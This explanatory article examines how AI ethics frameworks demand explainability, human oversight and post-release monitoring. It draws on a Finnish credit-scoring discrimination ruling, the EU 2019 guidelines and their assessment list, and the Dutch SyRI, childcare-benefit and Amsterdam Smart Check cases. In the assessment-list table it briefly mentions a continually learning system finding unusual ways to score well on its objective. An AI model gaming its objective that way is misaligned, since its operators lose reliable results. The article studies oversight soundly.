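# Explainability and human oversight as requirements in AI ethics frameworks

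## Terms, and how guidance differs from law

Ethics frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) are published sets of principles or requirements for people who build or use AI systems. Governments, expert groups and companies have written them, and they usually have no legal force. Researchers have surveyed dozens of these documents, and many share three requirements: people should get reasons for what a system decides about them, somebody should be able to intervene, and whoever runs the system should keep checking it for error and bias after release.

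A loan refusal in Finland shows why AI ethics frameworks demand explainability and human oversight. In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, who lived in a thinly populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first replied that it owed him no justification, then that the refusal rested on a score from an outside credit-scoring service, according to *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The man had no payment defaults on record, so the service scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Nobody looked at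 his income, and he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

The man could not have known that his mother tongue counted against him unless the lender gave him a reason for the refusal. A loan officer with the authority to override the score could have asked what he earned. A lender that regularly compared its refusals across groups would have noticed that men fared worse, although in this case reading the scoring rules would have been enough.

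The man went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. The man had a version of it, but only through public authorities, and the ruling came more than two and a half years after the refusal.

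### Guidance, standards and law

The tribunal could act because Finland had a Non-Discrimination Act. If there had been only a published principle of fairness, the man could have cited it, but nobody could have enforced it.

Anyone can issue ethics guidance. An expert group wrote the European guidelines of 2019, under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. An organisation that ignores either document breaks no law merely by doing so, but it may lose customers, reputation or a contract.

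Technical standards come from international standards bodies such as ISO and national ones such as Danish Standards, and they give much more detail on how to build, test and document a product. Following them is also normally voluntary, but a statute can give them legal weight. The main example is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the standards now in preparation as a way to translate the Act's legal requirements into concrete processes. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement. A company may lawfully choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show compliance by other means.

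Parliaments and the authorities they empower make binding law. Anyone who breaches it can face an order to stop, a fine or a claim for damages, even if they never endorsed the principle behind the rule. The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the Finnish case, those would roughly be the scoring service and Svea Ekonomi. The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment of July 2026 moved the date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the new date holds whether or not the standards are ready. Meanwhile, equality and data protection law still bind European lenders.

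Guidance can become binding when a legal agreement requires a company to take account of it. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), a settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that used AI models to decide on student loans. Earnest denied the allegations, but it signed an *Assurance of Discontinuance* that requires its governance programme to reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" for managing AI risk. The clause names no particular framework, so what it covers is open to argument. The Attorney General can nevertheless enforce the agreement in court, while other lenders may ignore the same guidance.

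Finland is a more direct case of a demand becoming law. Its Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA) announced in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) that, under amendments due to take effect in November 2026, lenders must generally give written reasons for a refusal when the applicant asks. Svea Ekonomi's first reply would ordinarily breach that rule. The same review also shows that a legal duty does not guarantee compliance. Seven years after the tribunal's ruling, some credit institutions had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

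### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability is the ability to give people reasons for an AI system's output that suit their knowledge and needs. An auditor may be satisfied with a table of statistical weights that someone buying building materials couldn't understand.

Interpretability is a property of the model itself, and a model has it when a person with suitable training can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. Transparency is how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it.

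A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. The Finnish score was simple enough for anyone to follow, since it added up points for group membership, yet the applicant at first got no reason for the decision. A developer can make a large neural network highly transparent by publishing every parameter and still be unable to tell anyone why it produced a given output. A lender can keep a complicated model secret but test it, changing one input at a time, until the lender can tell an applicant that a somewhat higher income would have changed the decision. That applicant has a usable reason from a model that is neither open nor interpretable. The reason an applicant gets may also be inaccurate. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's staff picked reasons for refusal from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the real ones. The office also said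 that when an automatic tool failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application without being able to see how the model worked.

Definitions of these terms vary a lot, even within one agency. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the output means for the user. NIST's *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) tied transparency to whether the output is enough to judge compliance, and interpretability to whether people can base a meaningful decision on it. The 2019 European guidelines add a fourth term, explicability, for a wider principle that covers open processes, stated capabilities and explainable decisions. Comparing frameworks therefore requires checking how each one defines its terms.

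### Who oversees, and from where

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can intervene, override it or stop it. The usual terms for the person's role are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command".

A human-in-the-loop takes part in every decision before it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate, because the process yields no decision without a human contribution. One of its examples is a judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending and must still decide on parole or the sentence.

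A human-on-the-loop monitors a running system and can intervene without taking part in every decision. For example, a safety operator might watch a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and step in when something looks wrong. On the screen, this can look much like having a human-in-the-loop, but a human-in-the-loop system waits for approval, while a human-on-the-loop system allows a short time for a veto and then goes ahead. If the operator is distracted, the system that needs approval stalls, and the one that allows a veto continues unchecked.

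In a human-in-command approach, people decide whether, when and how to use a system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes this as a higher-level perspective, in which humans determine the system's overall functioning. For example, a lender's managers are in command when they choose whether a purchased credit score can decide a loan application without a check of the applicant's income.

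The European guidelines of 2019 count all three as oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term for someone on the loop who is prepared for the task and really able to intervene. They argue that a clerk who must click "approve" on every case, but never exercises judgment, is in the loop without overseeing anything. The wider definition is more convenient for comparing frameworks, but their point about the clerk holds on either definition, and it matters for any rule that merely requires a human to be present.

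Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People can have this bias without being lazy. A loan officer may be showing it if she rejects an applicant with a steady salary and a clean payment record because the machine's score is low.

The power to intervene can add unfairness as well as remove it. According to the Attorney General, Earnest's underwriters could, until 2018, override the model on both approval and price, with no written policy for exceptions and no practice of recording them. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can introduce errors and biases, and they worry most about designs that give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

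Their framework also separates oversight by what the overseer can see. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in real time, while a system designer follows results over many patients at what they call the systemic layer. This is where a slow loss of accuracy or a gap between groups first becomes visible, and a compliance officer may then order retraining. In lending, an officer reviewing a single file likewise cannot tell that men are faring worse.

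### Robustness, drift and bias

Technical robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended despite errors, attacks and changed conditions. Changed conditions are the usual reason for checking a system after release.

Data drift is a change in the inputs a system receives compared with those it was built on. A lender that trained its model on salaried workers and then starts to attract students has data drift. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome being predicted. In a recession, for example, people with the same income and credit record may default more often than before. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given those inputs. Engineers can look for data drift in the applications alone, but to confirm concept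 drift they generally need to know who repaid, which can take years.

Bias monitoring means repeatedly measuring whether a system's errors or outcomes differ unfairly between groups. It uses much of the same data as drift detection, and often the same staff, but the two don't necessarily belong under the same heading. NIST treats ongoing performance tests as a matter of validity and reliability, and puts harmful bias under fairness.

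### Legitimacy and lawful use

Lawful use of an AI system complies with the law governing the activity. For a lender, that includes equality and data protection law; for an army, it includes the law of war. No special AI statute is needed, and the Finnish tribunal ruled without one. A year later, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman dealt with another complaint against Svea Ekonomi, this time over an upper age limit. The ombudsman applied the EU's general data protection law and ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019).

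Legitimacy is the rightfulness of exercising power over people, and perceived legitimacy is whether those people accept it as rightful. A survey can measure their acceptance, but it can't establish that the power is rightful, which requires an argument.

An act can be legal but lack legitimacy. Suppose a parliament validly passes a law that lets a welfare office cut benefits based on a secret score. The cuts would be lawful, but many people would deny that they were legitimate, because the law gives those who lose money no reasons and no appeal.

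People can also accept an act that is neither lawful nor legitimate. Customers may be pleased with a lender's instant decisions while its scoring illegally marks down other applicants, and their satisfaction does not remedy the discrimination. Finland may have been in a somewhat similar position before 2018. Non-Discrimination Ombudsman Kirsi Pimiä, in a statement carried by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting, but did not consider the procedure itself exceptional. As far as her office knew, other lenders scored people in similar ways. The earlier lack of rulings is poor evidence of consent, since applicants cannot object to scoring methods they never learn about.

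### Three links to test

The case for the three demands rests on claims about what each of them achieves.

The first claim is that explanation supports legitimacy, because power over people is rightful only if they can learn the reasons for a decision and respond to them. The Finnish case partly supports this. Knowing the reason made it possible to challenge the refusal, but the reason also made the refusal look worse. Explanation may well be necessary for legitimacy but far from sufficient.

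Human oversight is supposed to keep the use of AI lawful, because a person who understands the rules can stop a system before it breaks them. This depends on whether overseers notice and correct more errors than they introduce. Finding out requires experiments as much as legal analysis.

Monitoring is supposed to keep a system robust. For drift, this is almost true by definition, since a model that nobody checks against changed conditions can stop working as intended without anyone knowing. Some frameworks also place bias monitoring under robustness, but it fits less well there. The Finnish score gave men fewer points by design, so it could have passed every test for drift and still discriminated.

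## The European ethics guidelines of 2019

The European guidelines of 2019 explicitly argue that decisions should be explained so that people can contest them. They also include a rule for systems that people cannot closely oversee. They cover drift under robustness, but bias mostly under other headings.

In June 2018, the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and policy recommendations for governments and EU institutions. The group had 52 members from 28 countries, including philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, company managers, trade unionists and consumer advocates. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes how they worked. Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, and her account is mostly friendly. The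 members had six months to write a first draft, which drew more than 500 comments, and three more months to finish the text. The rules of procedure required them to seek consensus and vote only if that failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. No member did so, although a note at the front of the document says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

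### How the text is built

The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and considers all three components necessary. Robustness is social as well as technical, because a system that works as designed can still do harm in the setting where people use it.

The group wrote guidance for only two of the three. On lawfulness, it named laws that already apply, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and anti-discrimination legislation, and assumed that readers comply with them. Inside Privacy (2019), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, noted that the guidelines do not discuss these legal obligations in detail. This division of labour is sensible, since an expert group cannot rewrite equality law, but it would have left a reader like Svea Ekonomi without enough help. The score the lender relied on was illegal, and it would have found warnings about unfair bias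 in the guidelines but nothing on what Finnish law forbade.

The group derived four principles from EU fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It then turned these into seven requirements, which the European Commission lists as human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The last chapter of the guidelines turns the requirements into questions for a project team. Explanation appears both as a principle and as part of the transparency requirement. Human oversight appears only as a requirement, based on the principle of respect for human autonomy.

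### From explanation to contestability

One of the group's two reasons for explicability is that it builds and maintains users' trust. This is a weak basis for a duty to explain, because if trust were all that mattered, a lender with satisfied customers could stop explaining its decisions, and a reassuring but false explanation would be as good as a true one.

The other reason is better. It starts from fairness, which for the group has a substantive side (no unfair bias, and a just distribution of benefits and costs) and a procedural side. Written out in steps, the argument is:

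1. A fair procedure lets people contest what an AI system, or the humans who operate it, decided about them, and lets them obtain effective redress.
2. Nobody can duly contest a decision without knowing who is accountable for it and how it came about.
3. So a fair procedure needs an identifiable decision-maker and a process that somebody can explain to affected people.

The second step depends heavily on the word "duly". People can object to almost anything without knowing the reasons. The Finnish applicant could have complained that the refusal felt wrong, but he needed the reasons to make a case for discrimination. An exception is someone whom a lender has confused with a namesake, who can clear up the mistake with a passport, however the model works. But that error is in the facts about the person, not in how the system weighs them.

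Under this argument, people are owed only as much explanation as they need to challenge a decision, which is usually far less than a full account of the model. An explanation achieves little unless somebody has the authority to reconsider the decision.

The group linked explicability to Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. This link strengthens the argument, because a remedy is hardly effective if people lack the information to use it. But it does not by itself create a legal right to an explanation from every lender, because Article 47 protects people whose rights under EU law have been violated, and an ordinary refusal of credit violates none. However, an applicant may need an explanation to find out whether a refusal violated their rights.

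### When nobody can explain the model

The guidelines do not require an explanation in every case, because developers cannot always say why a model produced a particular output or which combination of inputs led to it. For these "black boxes" they allow other measures, namely traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. Traceability means keeping a record of the data and the model behind a decision, and auditability means that an examiner can inspect the algorithms, data and design. The system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. How much explicability it needs depends on the context and on how serious a wrong output would be, so a system that recommends songs needs less than one that proposes critical medical treatment.

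This concession is hard to reconcile with the argument from contestability. If a record of the inputs is enough for a person to contest a refusal, explanation is less necessary than the argument implies. Otherwise, the person cannot duly contest the decision, and the procedure is unfair by the group's own standard. In practice these measures mostly help auditors. An applicant might usefully learn from a trace that the lender used an outdated income figure, but if the figure was correct, she would not learn why it led to a refusal.

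One solution is to read the condition about fundamental rights strictly. The right to an effective remedy is one of those rights, so a lender could use an unexplainable model only if applicants still had a real way to challenge the result, such as a new decision by an employee who does not see the score. The group did not spell this out, and a company could easily read the passage as permission to keep complete logs without explaining any decisions.

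### Oversight, and the testing that makes up for its absence

Oversight is meant to keep an AI system from undermining human autonomy or causing other adverse effects. The group named three arrangements, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, but defined some of them differently from other writers. Under its human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitors it in operation, so an engineer's corrections to a model before launch count as oversight. Under human-in-command, the person also considers the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects. The group also wanted public enforcers to be able to exercise oversight within their mandates.

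The group wrote that human-in-the-loop oversight, the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". The requirement for human oversight therefore cannot simply mean that a person approves every decision. A bank that screens card payments for fraud has only a moment to decide on each one, and an employee who had to approve them all would bring payments to a halt. In other settings, a person could take part in every decision but would mainly add delay or new mistakes.

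The group therefore added a rule that, other things being equal, a system needs more extensive testing and stricter governance when people are less able to oversee it. The bank may let its fraud filter block payments without review, but it must then know much more about how the filter behaves, and somebody must answer for the results.

Testing can only partly replace human oversight. The bank can test the filter on more cases than any clerk could read and measure how often it blocks honest customers. But an ordinary test will not reveal that a particular customer has just moved abroad, which a clerk would learn by phoning her. A company also cannot work out from the rule how much testing makes up for a missing reviewer.

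More worryingly, the rule that less oversight calls for more testing also implies that more oversight calls for less, so a company could hire a reviewer to cut its testing budget. The wording offers some protection because it refers to the oversight a human can actually exercise. A clerk who only clicks "approve" exercises none, so on a fair reading the company still has to do the tests.

### Where drift and bias belong

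The robustness requirement is that a system behave reliably and as intended, even when its operating environment changes or when people or other systems interact with it in a hostile way. This in effect covers data drift and concept drift. Unfair bias falls under the fairness requirement and partly under data governance, which covers the quality and integrity of data.

Separating robustness from fairness is reasonable, but some problems involve both and can be missed by teams that each handle one. Suppose a credit model slowly loses accuracy only for recent immigrants. If they make up a small share of applicants, overall accuracy barely changes, and a robustness team that monitors only the average won't notice the decline. A fairness team that compared the groups only at launch would miss it too. To detect it, someone has to keep measuring accuracy for each group.

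### What changed after the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed only two components of trustworthy AI, technical robustness and "ethical purpose", which included obedience to the law. Many commenters complained that this mixed up law and ethics. Smuha reports that the group formed a small legal task force to review the text, and lawfulness became a separate component.

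The group reduced the draft's five principles to four by dropping beneficence, the duty to do good, which had been one of the draft's most controversial points. It also cut the ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and human oversight with respect for human autonomy. It added societal and environmental well-being as a new heading.

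The justification for explicability changed more than these numbers indicate. The draft treated explicability as a precondition for informed consent, because people should know what a system does before they agree to deal with it. It also provided for redress under the principle of justice and for a human-centred appeal under fundamental rights, but the group had not yet used either to justify explicability. The later argument, that people need explanations in order to challenge decisions, suits the Finnish case far better. The applicant obtained a ruling because he had grounds for a challenge, while informed consent would only have let him accept the score or go without the credit.

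In the draft, the group already admitted that explaining neural networks was an open problem, next to its statement that people must be able to understand why a trustworthy system behaved as it did. The group added its provision for black boxes, with a list of other measures, only in the final text.

The rule on testing also changed. The draft called for more testing the more autonomous a system was, while the final version calls for more testing the less human oversight there is. For example, a credit score that adds up points has hardly any autonomy, so it would need little testing under the draft. But if it handles thousands of applications an hour, nobody oversees the individual results, so it would need a lot of testing under the final version.

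The draft linked bias more closely to robustness. Under that heading, the group asked which other data sources or models could eliminate bias, and whether a biased result should trigger a fall-back plan. It also warned that results nobody can reproduce may lead to unintended discrimination. The draft also covered bias under a separate requirement of non-discrimination, which included a question about continuous tests for bias.

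### The 2020 self-assessment list

The group tried out its questions between June and December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), and the group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The final list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), came out in July 2020. It is a questionnaire that an organisation fills in about its own system, preferably with a team that includes lawyers and front-end staff as well as developers. The questions on what happens to a system over time are spread over five of the seven requirements:

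| Subject | What the team has to consider | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-learning systems | Whether it has taken specific oversight and control measures for them | Human agency and oversight |
| Accuracy | Whether it has steps in place to monitor and document accuracy | Technical robustness and safety |
| Effects of use | Whether the system's operation could invalidate its training data or assumptions | Technical robustness and safety |
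| Continual learning | Whether the system keeps learning in use, and might find unusual ways to score well on its objective | Technical robustness and safety |
| Inputs and outputs | Whether it continuously assesses the quality of both | Transparency |
| Bias | Whether it tests and monitors for bias over the whole life cycle | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Reports from outside | Whether suppliers, workers or affected people can report risks and biases | Accountability |

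None of the questions uses the word "drift". The closest to a check for data drift is under transparency, where the group suggests automatic tests for missing values, gaps in supply, faulty sensors and scores outside the expected range. Such tests would catch a broken data feed but might miss a lender's gradual shift from salaried workers to students, since every student's form could be complete and every score plausible. Concept drift would have to be detected by monitoring accuracy, and the group warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure. If five borrowers in a hundred default, a model that approves everyone is right 95% of the time but is useless for identifying defaulters. The group suggests also counting false positives and false negatives.

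The question about the effects of use points to a problem a lender could easily overlook. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Once a model starts to refuse a certain kind of applicant, the lender gets no more evidence about such applicants. If those refusals are a mistake, retraining the model on the lender's own records may never reveal it.

Continual learning differs from drift because the model changes while the world may stay the same. The glossary describes the risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training interferes with what a model learned before. A company could therefore approve a system after careful tests and be running a rather different one a year later. Another of the questions is whether the company can tell when a system has changed enough to justify a new review of its robustness.

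On oversight, the team must consider whether the overseers have had specific training, whether there is a stop button or a safe way to abort, and whether procedures exist to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much.

The list is weaker on explanation. Its introduction to the topic repeats the argument that affected people should understand decisions, as far as possible, so that they can contest them. But the two questions that follow are about whether the team explained the decisions to *users* and whether it keeps surveying users on how well they understand. Elsewhere the list calls the people a system affects "subjects" and often names them separately from users. In the Finnish case, the user was presumably the lender, and the applicant was the subject. A team could therefore answer yes to both questions without having explained anything to any applicant.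 A later question, under accountability, covers mechanisms for redress, but a person who has received no reasons will find those hard to use.

### Criticisms and replies

Criticism began with the draft. AlgorithmWatch, which reported the Finnish case, commented on it jointly with members of a Swiss research task force on big data. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (2019) gives their conclusion in its title. Smuha records a related complaint from the consultation, that trust belongs between people and a machine cannot earn it. In response, the expert group added a paragraph to the final text to state that trustworthiness also concerns the people and processes around a system.

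The principles in AI ethics documents are often criticised as too abstract to guide anyone. The group knew this and wanted to go beyond listing principles, and its assessment questions are a real attempt at this. In the draft, it promised tailored versions for medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling by law enforcement. It had meant to test the list on a few such uses before publication but could not do so by the deadline. Even the 2020 list rarely indicates what a good answer would be, so a team that checks accuracy once a year can truthfully say that it monitors accuracy. No single threshold could suit both a song recommender and a hospital, so each sector has to supply the detail. Until a sector does, the guidance for it remains abstract.

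Nobody can enforce the guidelines. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that organisations could ignore parts of the assessment list, and that no certification scheme yet allowed companies to signal that they followed the rest. The draft guidelines had announced a mechanism for formal endorsement. The high-level group also declined to guarantee that a system assessed with its questions would meet the seven requirements. Some critics suspected "ethics washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding law.

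Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that an expert group has no power to make law, and that many EU laws already applied to AI. This defends the group but not the Commission, which chose the mandate. She has stronger evidence in the group's second document, the policy recommendations of June 2019, where it urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives. A group trying to prevent regulation would be unlikely to have proposed this. The AI Act later made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

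The suspicion of industry influence is harder to settle. Going by the affiliations in the draft, more than twenty members came from companies, investment firms or business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Airbus and Bayer. The European consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC had one member each, and so did the European Trade Union Confederation. Smuha answers that under the consensus rule no camp could impose its views, and that on the most disputed points, such as the risks of artificial general intelligence, members often did not divide by camp. But a consensus rule is better at preventing additions than omissions, because a determined minority can hold out until a sentence is weakened. If consensus fails and the group votes, a large bloc has the advantage. Outsiders can't easily check what happened in the meetings. The final text is at least not uniformly lenient towards industry.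 Where principles conflict and no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the group says the system should not go ahead in that form.

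## Dutch welfare fraud detection: explanation and legitimate public power

Welfare recipients have an especially strong claim to an explanation. They can't switch states the way a borrower can switch lenders, and officials can ask for their bank statements, visit their homes and cut off their income. Two Dutch fraud detection systems are useful for examining that claim. The national government kept one secret, and a court struck down the rules behind it. Amsterdam later opened another to outside scrutiny. That system was explainable but still turned out to be unfair, and the city abandoned it.

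### SyRI in court

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was the Dutch government's system for finding people worth investigating for benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and other public bodies could form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to link their files. Officials had compared files long before SyRI received its own legislation in 2014. In a project that started in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities.

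The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked, as far as the State revealed it. An agency linked the files and replaced names with pseudonyms. A risk model then gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and anyone who reached a fixed threshold became a potential hit. One warning sign might be two benefit recipients who were registered at different addresses but lived together. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate reviewed the hits with the names restored and removed those they thought mistaken. The Minister then sent "risk reports" on the remaining people to the bodies that had requested the project.

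A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and no agency could impose a penalty based on the report alone. But it could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could obtain it on request. The authorities had no duty to tell the person named in it. The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, fines and civic integration, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.

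Several civil rights groups sued the State, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society. The necessity requirement includes a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

The court agreed with the State on some points. It accepted that fraud was costly enough to justify new measures, and it did not object to risk profiles as such. It also accepted, as a working assumption, that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, although the legislation allowed for it.

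The State lost mainly because nobody could check its account of the system. The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but it withheld the risk model and the warning signs even from the court, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The court said it therefore could not assess whether the description was correct. It also could not see how the inspectorate had validated the model.

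In February 2020 the court held that this secrecy left people without adequate protection. People who were the subject of a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and others could not find out whether the authorities had processed their data on proper grounds. The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which the court did not consider necessarily disproportionate. But because the system could process large amounts of data and used risk profiles, the court saw a risk that it would inadvertently make links based on bias, for example about poverty or an immigration background. The court could not tell whether the safeguards against discrimination were good enough, and it counted this against the State, though it did not find that SyRI discriminated. Analysts checked for mistaken hits, but this did not settle the question because how they made the final selection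 was also secret.

The court refused to order the State to disclose the risk model, so the judgment does not create a duty to publish government algorithms. The court also left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for the lack of insight into the model. Besides the secrecy, the legislation let an enormous amount of data into the system, and no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed it. The judgment is more plausibly read narrowly, as allowing a state to keep a risk model from the public only if somebody independent can check it.

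 a state may keep a risk model from the public only if somebody independent can check it.

### The childcare benefits scandal

A worse failure came to light in 2019, while the SyRI case was before the court. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

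Nationality was one of the model's inputs. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and a parliamentary committee found that the treatment of the parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Like the Finnish loan applicant, the parents could hardly object to a criterion they did not know about. They also needed officials who were willing to reconsider.

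### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid these problems. The city's caseworkers review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of the cases. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

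The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how each characteristic affects a score. The model used 15 characteristics, among them the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Anyone could read about the system in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, and the city gave journalists the code and several versions of the model.

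The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead despite these objections.

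For its bias tests, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, which the journalists obtained by sending their own tests to the city to run on the real data:

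| Who did the screening | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often, and non-Western ones almost twice as often as Western ones | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western applicants | Gap to the disadvantage of men remained |
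| Corrected model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

The city made the correction by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The reweighting closed the gap between the two nationality groups but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

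Which group the first model treated worse also depended on the measure. By the city's measure, it treated non-Dutch applicants worse, wrongly flagging 17.7% of them compared with 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of Dutch applicants and 33.3% of non-Dutch applicants.

For about three months in mid-2023, the corrected model screened real applications. The gaps reversed, investigations mostly increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance, since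 a short pilot produces a limited number of wrong flags.

In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot, and it abandoned the whole project in the autumn of 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* cites political pressure as well as the poor results.

The city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which it could have done without an explainable model. Being able to read the model also didn't reveal why the bias had reversed. The city's openness was more useful, because outsiders could confirm the figures and the council could argue about the variables before the pilot started. Some critics would go further and have governments stop using algorithms to detect fraud. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely,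 but she considers whether governments should therefore stop using them for this purpose a difficult question.

### Why power needs reasons

The SyRI judgment rests on the right to private life. Philosophers have offered a broader argument, which would apply even if a system used no sensitive data at all. Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, presents it roughly as follows:

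1. Power over other people is in tension with their freedom, their equality and their collective self-government, even when the powerful mean well.
2. A good aim does not remove this tension. The powerful must also follow proper procedures, and they must have the right to exercise the power, which for governing means democratic authorisation.
3. Citizens cannot enforce procedures or withdraw authorisation if they have no way to know what is going on. So reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately.
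4. They can determine this only if the powerful can explain how decisions come about and who makes them.

In one of Lazar's examples, a town secretly uses a computer to pick 100 litter wardens at random and keeps no record of the choice. A warden then orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. Neither you nor any bystander can establish that she is a real warden, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

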